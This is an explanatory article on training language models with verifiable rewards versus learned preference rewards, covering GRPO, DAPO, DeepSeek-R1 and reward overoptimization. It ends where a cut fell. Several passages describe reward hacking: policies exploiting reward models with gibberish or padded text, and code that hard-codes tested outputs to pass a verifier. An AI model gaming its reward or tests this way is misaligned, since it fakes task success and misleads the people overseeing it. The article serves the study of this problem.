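# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards compared with learned preference rewards

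## How language models are rewarded in training

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. The model writes code or an answer to a mathematics problem, and the program returns a reward if the code passes its tests or the answer matches the known one. Training then makes rewarded responses more probable. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its rewards from a second neural network, which developers have trained to predict which of two responses people will judge better. The two methods share most of their techniques, and models that reason at length before answering still rely heavily on both, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

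### From text predictor to policy

Developers first train a language model to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, they run a very large corpus through a neural network and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but continuing a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave this mismatch as their reason for training further. Developers call the later stages post-training. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, much of the effort in model development has moved to post-training as pretraining data has become saturated.

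A model produces a response by sampling. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until a token that marks the end is drawn. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over possible actions is called a policy, and in both RLHF and RLVR the policy is the model being trained.

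Many policies generate a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Because this text is part of the response, an update that makes the response more probable also makes the reasoning more probable, whether or not it is sound.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeating three steps. The model generates several responses to each of many prompts, the responses are scored, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. For example, if the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the update makes those two responses more probable, and the model may solve the problem in three of eight attempts the next time. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce responses written by people or other models, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone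 to write out a solution. Because the model learns from its own responses, a solution it never generates is never rewarded.

### Scores learned from human comparisons

Much of what people ask of an assistant has no formula for a good response. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where a judge has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning needs far too many samples for people to grade each one by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) solved this problem by fitting a reward function to a modest number of human judgements and then training against that function. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots, not text. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The method needed feedback on less than 1% of the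 agent's interactions with its environment.

The fitted network is a reward model. In the version for text it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, z is the difference, 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the estimated chance that one player beats another is based on the difference between their ratings.

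Fitting the reward model means finding parameters that make people's actual choices likely. For each comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. If the person picked B, the correction moves the two scores closer together.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt for training the reward model. Finally, the researchers trained the policy against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change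 the policy. Labelers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The labels behind this success were noisy. Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted the choices of a held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model of this kind estimates what a particular set of people tend to prefer, so its scores are affected by their disagreements and by its own errors.

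### The KL penalty

The policy does not train on the score alone. Both methods, in their standard form, maximise the average of

reward − β × log( π(response) / π_ref(response) )

where π(response) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(response) is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from which the training started, and β is a number that the developers choose. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting one. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. If training has made some response 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.05 the penalty takes 0.15 off that response's reward.

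*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application of the method to Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response. It also keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, since the model's scores mean little for text unlike anything in the comparisons. Only the second reason depends on the reward being learned.

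### Scores from a program

RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks a response and returns the reward, usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. In one of Lambert's examples, the policy has to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. It writes out its additions and puts the final answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. The verifier checks only the content of the box, which it extracts with a simple text search, and returns 1 if it matches 77.

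The verifier checks code by running it, because many different programs can be correct. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the policy's function and checks that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. If all three tests pass, the reward is 1. Some developers give partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open recipe for post-training, used about 30,000 prompts and, based on pilot runs, set the reward for a correct response at 10 instead of 1. Half the prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The range of checks has since widened. *What is RLVR?* (Kyars, 2026), an online reference book, includes formal proofs, the use of software tools and tasks in which a model acts inside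 a simulated environment.

Replacing the learned reward model with a verifier changes little else in training. Developers no longer need to collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the remaining pipeline as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning against the verifier. The policy still samples responses to prompts, and an algorithm such as PPO still raises the probability of those that score well. The objective is also the same, including the KL penalty, except that the verifier's output replaces the reward model's score. People still supply the standard of correctness, but they do so in advance by writing the reference answers and tests.

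The recipe that gave RLVR its name still used a reward model. Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR only after a round of training on preferences, so their starting model had already been shaped by comparisons between responses. PPO also needs a value model, a second network that estimates during a response how much reward to expect, and they got their best results when they initialised it from a general reward model. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's did not help and made the results noisier.

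### What a reward can miss

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. With a learned reward, the textbook case is a policy that drifts into writing poor text, or even gibberish, that the reward model scores highly, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes. Milder forms start from small biases in the reward model. In the summarization work, when an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a model can gain reward by padding its summaries.

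Verifiers have different weaknesses. In the Fibonacci example, a function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and nonsense for every other input would earn the full reward. This is a false positive, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, for instance because the policy wrote "seventy-seven" and the program accepts only digits.

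Rewards also differ in how much of the response they cover, regardless of whether a person or a program sets the standard. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A process reward scores the individual steps, so in the sum of primes, a mistake at 28 + 13 would lower the reward even if a later mistake happened to cancel it. Both examples of verifiers above give outcome rewards, and so did the reward model for summaries, which scored each summary as a whole.

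### Counting successes over several attempts

A policy's responses to the same problem vary, so a claim that it "can solve" the problem should include the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled response is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured both for Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 70.2% of them.

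To estimate pass@k for one problem, they drew n samples, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct response. Take the policy that solved its problem in two of eight attempts, and let k be 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight samples, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong ones. So pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while pass@1 is 25%. The average over all problems gives the figure for a benchmark. A shortcut suggests itself, which is to treat the 25% as exact and compute 1 − 0.75^4. It gives 68%, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

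A high pass@k overstates how useful a model is to a user, because somebody has to find the correct response among the k. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning produced at least one working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, solved 44.5%. Pass@k is still more informative for a researcher who wants to know which problems a model can solve at all, and much of the argument over RLVR depends on it.

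### How the two methods developed

Research on learning from preferences began with games and robots in 2017, moved to summaries in 2020, and led to InstructGPT in 2022. A smaller line of work used known answers instead. In STaR (the "self-taught reasoner", 2022), researchers had a model write chains of thought for questions with known answers, then trained it on the chains that reached the correct answer. Lambert regards this as close to reinforcement learning in effect, though STaR filters its samples differently. Other groups used code execution or proof checking as feedback, and at least one had already used PPO with simple right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. Lambert and colleagues therefore presented their method as a simplification of earlier ones. Their contribution was to use it within a general post-training recipe, on instructions as well as mathematics, while checking that the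 model kept its other abilities.

The *Tülu 3* team also named the method RLVR. Lambert recalls that they first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But "ground truth" suggests a single right answer, and a programming task or an instruction with constraints has many acceptable responses, which can be identified only by checking them. *Tülu 3* appeared in November 2024, after OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of this kind of training. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits the DeepSeek work with showing that outcome rewards alone can bring out strong reasoning. The rest of the industry quickly adopted the approach.

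### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards are safer than learned preference rewards. Optimists argue that a program applying a fixed rule is harder to game than a network's prediction of human preferences, and easier for people to inspect. Lambert writes that models in mathematics and code are robust to overoptimization, in which further training against an imperfect reward lowers true quality, although Lambert and colleagues had earlier reported it in their own runs. Sceptics answer that a test suite covers only what its writer thought to test, and that rewarding the outcome leaves the chain of thought unexamined. How often trained policies exploit such gaps, and whether people could tell, are empirical questions.

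The other dispute is about what the training adds. Suppose that a base model solves a problem once in a hundred samples and the trained model solves it nearly every time. Pass@1 has risen greatly, but the base model could already produce the solution. Some researchers think RLVR mostly has this effect, called sharpening, in which training shifts probability toward responses that the base model could already produce. Others think that long enough training builds solutions that the base model would practically never have sampled. A third view is that part of the measured gain may come from better-formatted answers or from test questions that appeared in the pretraining data. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, accepts that the method works where answers can be checked, but argues that claims of better reasoning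 should be treated as provisional until the experiments behind them include a small set of controls.

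## How training on verified answers works, step by step

Both disputes depend on the details of a single training step, such as how many responses the policy samples for each problem and what the algorithm does when all of them are wrong. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company then used it to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO works with any source of reward, and the 2024 paper used a learned reward model.

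### From rewards to advantages

A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, where G is often 8 or 16. The verifier scores each response, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

R_i is the reward of response i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The advantage A_i measures how much better response i scored than the policy's other attempts at the same prompt.

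Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a faulty step in a response that reached the right answer also gets +1.73.

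The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages here. If a correct response earned 10 instead of 1, as in *Tülu 3*, the mean and standard deviation would also be ten times as large, so the advantages would be the same. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives wrong responses −1 instead of 0, which also leaves the advantages at +1.73 and −0.58.

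### From advantages to an update

Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following objective, averaged over the prompts in the batch:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_it × A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × KL_it ]

Here o_i is response i, |o_i| is its length in tokens, and t is the position of a token within it. The first sum runs over the responses in the group and the second over the tokens in each response. KL_it estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that token, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The ratio ρ_it is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, replacing any value outside the range with the nearer limit. ε is often 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

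The ratio is needed because developers often update the policy several times from one round of sampling. In *DAPO*, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the algorithm uses these 8,192 responses for 16 updates. All ratios equal 1 at the first update, because the current policy is still the one that wrote the responses, and they move away from 1 as later updates change the policy.

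For a token from a correct response in the example, the term in the objective is ρ × 1.73, which grows as the token becomes more probable. At a ratio of 1.2 the term reaches 2.08 and stops growing, so the token no longer affects the parameter update. For a token from a wrong response, the term improves as the token becomes less probable, until the ratio reaches 0.8. If other updates raise that token's ratio above 1.2, the minimum selects the unclipped value, and the gradient still acts to lower the token's probability. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for large changes in the rewarded direction but still allows changes in the wrong direction to be corrected.

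### Why difficulty matters

If all eight responses are correct (mean 1) or all eight are wrong (mean 0), every reward equals the mean. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation are then both 0, so the advantage would be 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for models that use tools in mathematics, avoids this by adding a small constant to the divisor. Every advantage in the group is then 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty.

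If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group are correct or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, this chance is below 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, 10% for one it solves a quarter of the time, and 66% for one it solves either 5% or 95% of the time.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give the model nothing to learn from. Groups of 64 would cut the share to 17%. Llama had solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and had never solved another 4.0%.

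A training problem is useful when the current policy solves it some of the time. A set of problems that suits a model at the start of training suits it less well later, because more of them become problems the policy always solves. Problems for which the policy produces no correct samples matter for the dispute over whether RLVR can build new abilities.

### What PPO does differently

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses the same clipped objective but gets its advantages from a value model, whose prediction of the final reward at token t is V_t. Without discounting of later rewards, the usual estimate of the advantage is

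A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = R_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

R_t is 0 until the last token, where the response receives its reward. Each δ is a change in the prediction, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight on later changes shrinks. With λ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V_t. If the value model predicted 0.25 at some token and the response turned out to be correct, that token's advantage is 0.75. GRPO in effect uses the group's mean reward as the prediction for every token and then rescales the result.

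The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it greatly increases the memory and computation needed for training. It also has to predict the final reward from a partial response, which is difficult when the chain of thought is long because later text may contradict an earlier claim.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 2.4 billion active parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was set to 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close when it was set to 1.0. On this evidence, GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning, and a well-tuned PPO run may perform about as well.

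### Corrections to GRPO

*DAPO* used plain GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. The trained model scored 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. The paper's own algorithm, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), reached 50% in half the training steps that DeepSeek had used.

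Dynamic sampling, added last, produced the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%. It discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is filled with prompts that have both correct and wrong responses. This requires more sampling per update, but in these runs the model still reached the same performance sooner.

DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, while keeping the lower limit at 0.8. In the first runs, the policy's responses to a prompt had become nearly identical, and the researchers traced part of the problem to clipping. With the original ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping sets in. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens much more than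 likely ones. If each round of sampling moved the 0.01 token exactly to its limit, it would need 13 rounds to reach a probability of 0.1 under the old limit and 10 under the new one.

DAPO also changes how length enters the objective. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a wrong response of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens. *DAPO* reports that long responses full of gibberish and repetition were not penalized enough, and response length grew unhealthily. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. It also changes the default of punishing responses that reach the length limit even if their reasoning is sound. Ignoring these responses in the update raised the score from 30% to 36%. The final version subtracts a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 between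 16,384 and 20,480 tokens. *DAPO* adds its changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") in March 2025. According to Bay and Yearick, it removes the division by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation causes what Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, the first GRPO update for a prompt equals a vector pointing from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, multiplied by the standard deviation. Without the division by standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared.

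| Correct responses out of 8 | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, a prompt with one success in eight attempts gets 66% of the weight of one with four, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO puts more weight on very hard and very easy prompts than an algorithm that maximises the average success rate.

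Whether this is a fault depends on what the developers want. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a success rate that training could change directly. After 150 steps, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. The simulation used no language model, and Dr. GRPO's smaller multipliers also make its steps smaller unless a higher learning rate compensates. The result is a reason to test the extra weight on real models before treating it as an error.

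### Why many recipes drop the KL penalty

The KL penalty is used partly because a reward model's scores are unreliable for unfamiliar text. That reason largely disappears with a verifier, because an answer matcher applies the same rule to any response. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out, adding that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics before other subjects, omit it to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), another recipe for mathematics with tools, does the same. Without the penalty, developers no longer need to run a frozen copy of the model alongside the policy.

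The penalty also helps keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, which still matters with verified rewards. DAPO relies on the higher clipping limit to prevent this collapse. DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1 but made it very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Every 400 steps, the team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The supplement gives another reason to be careful with the penalty in PPO, which subtracts it from the reward at every token. These penalties add up over a response, so they may discourage long chains of thought.

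### How developers build verifiers

In mathematics, comparing the text in the answer box with the reference answer works for "77", but it fails when the reference is x² + 3x − 2 and the policy writes 3x − 2 + x². Symbolic algebra software can solve this by parsing both expressions and checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. The DeepSeek team used one such library, SymPy, to select correct solutions for later supervised training. The *DAPO* researchers made the comparison easier by having a language model rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new answer is a + b + c. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, contains about 17,000 problems.

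Checking code requires tests that the policy hasn't seen. Contest websites often keep their own tests private, so DeepSeek made new ones for 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones on which slow solutions run out of time. The team then ran human contestants' submissions on these inputs. It threw out tests that accepted solutions failed, and from the rest it kept those that exposed flaws in rejected solutions. The tests can still miss mistakes that no submission in the collection contained. For tasks drawn from real software projects, the policy receives a bug description and the faulty code, and the verifier runs the project's unit tests on the repaired version.

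DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from R1's training because it is hard to determine whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct. If the policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can test each inference against the rules of logic, and the reward is 1 only if the checker accepts the whole proof. The verifier also has to reject proofs that contain placeholders, which Lean allows for unfinished parts. Somebody still has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and a proof of a badly translated statement earns the full reward.

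When an instruction sets checkable constraints, the verifier can be a short program. If a user asks for a reply of fewer than 100 words with no commas, the verifier counts the words and searches for commas. It gives the same reward to any reply that passes both checks, whether the reply is thoughtful or empty.

Verification sometimes relies on learned judgement. For some of the data in R1's later supervised stage, no fixed rule could compare the answers, so the team used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the response against the reference answer.

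### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Two months after the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint (2025), the *DAPO* researchers suspected that it had omitted details needed to reproduce the results. The version published in *Nature* that September gives many of the settings.

In the paper's purest experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3 Base without any supervised fine-tuning first, because they hypothesized that human examples might limit the ways of reasoning the model would try. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The team used a short template to have the model write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for using the tags, and neither scored the content of the reasoning. The team avoided neural reward models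 for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses in all. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the team used the most common answer among 16 samples instead of a single answer. Both figures are well above the human participants' average.

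Responses also grew steadily during training, to thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues report that the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and that at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. They attribute the longer responses to the model's own adaptation, but raising the length limit also contributed. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select because, according to the supplement, its pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

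### The full R1 pipeline

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model it intended for users, from the same base model in four stages.

1. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's responses with correct answers, and people and language models rewrote them in a conversational style. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
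2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards followed. An extra reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language, reduced language mixing at a slight cost in performance. The result was Dev2.
3. The team sampled new responses from the stage 2 model, kept the correct ones and added examples of writing, translation and other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others produced Dev3.
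4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined verified rewards for reasoning tasks with reward models for everything else.

The reward models in stage 4 follow the older method, except that DeepSeek-V3 supplies the comparisons. For helpfulness, it compared each pair of responses four times, with the order varied at random, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The helpfulness model scores only the final text that the user sees, so it interferes less with the reasoning. A second model, for safety, also scores the reasoning and was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The team used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

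| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (pass@1, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred responses (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, preferred responses (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The scores by stage suggest that verified rewards mainly improved mathematics, while preference rewards mainly improved results on preference benchmarks. Verified rewards raised AIME accuracy by 15 points between Dev1 and Dev2, while one of the two preference benchmarks rose slightly and the other fell slightly. The last stage added less than 2 points on AIME and 25.5 on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard scores call for some caution because the reward model learned from comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format,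 and so learned to predict a judge very similar to the benchmark's.

### A recipe from 2026

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) documents a more recent recipe in full, most of it taken directly from *DAPO*. The policy trains on DAPO-Math-17K with 16 responses per problem and clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28. The models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by industry standards.

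The new part addresses how much sampling it takes to find correct responses by chance. The researchers first train a model with ordinary DAPO, then start again from the same base model and use the trained one as a guide. In each group, the new policy generates 15 responses alone and one with help. Whenever it picks a token for the assisted response that is much less likely under the guide, the software replaces that token with one drawn from the guide. The assisted response counts in the update only if its final answer is correct, and the help ends after 60 steps. On both models, the method beat plain DAPO and needed fewer exploration steps, though that comparison leaves out the complete RLVR run that produced the guide.

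## The case for verified answers over learned preferences

A reward model only approximates what people want. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, so a policy trained hard enough against a reward model will exploit the model's errors. Verified rewards come from a fixed rule, such as an answer matcher or a test suite, which doesn't become less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from the comparisons used to train a reward model. The rule also takes little compute to run and never needs retraining. Developers can therefore train for longer before the reward stops tracking what they want.

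DeepSeek chose verified rewards for R1-Zero partly because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models. Guo and colleagues also objected that retraining a reward model takes computing resources and complicates the pipeline. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual reward model is prone to reward hacking and of limited use on complex reasoning tasks because it returns a number without first writing any chain of thought.

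The way GRPO normalizes rewards also favors verifiers. Once all eight responses to a problem are correct, a verifier's equal rewards produce no update, but a reward model almost never gives eight equal scores. Suppose eight equally good responses score 2.00, 2.01 and so on up to 2.07. Dividing by their small standard deviation turns these differences into advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, nearly as large as the +1.73 for a correct response when only two of eight succeed. The policy keeps updating, but only on the reward model's error.

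### Measuring the decline

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of responses at many points in training, which would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how true quality changed.

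They optimized with PPO, without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's own, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score follows these formulas:

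Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rise, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that rise. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The peak is at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and corresponds to picking the best of about 148 responses. Beyond d = 4, the selected responses are worse than the policy's ordinary ones. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height.

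Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000. The formula then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top-scoring response was a sentence about tornadoes and debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

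Larger reward models withstood optimization better. In the reinforcement learning runs, α barely depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the model grew, so the peak moved further out and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

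A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and warned that the formulas may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

The KL penalty, the standard defence in RLHF, offered little protection. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues note that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

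### Why the score turns down

Random error in a reward model can't by itself explain a decline in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. True quality then keeps rising as optimization raises the proxy score, by an average of 1 point for every 2, and the rest of the gain is noise.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to favor length in general. Training then produces answers far longer than any the labelers saw, where extra length no longer helps. Scoring answers with a fixed rule avoids this failure.

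The experiment leaves out one source of error, the gap between what human labelers choose and what they really want. The gold model had no such gap because it defined quality. Training on human preferences can exploit this gap as well.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in newer methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula. The evidence therefore supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

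Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Under their assumptions, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

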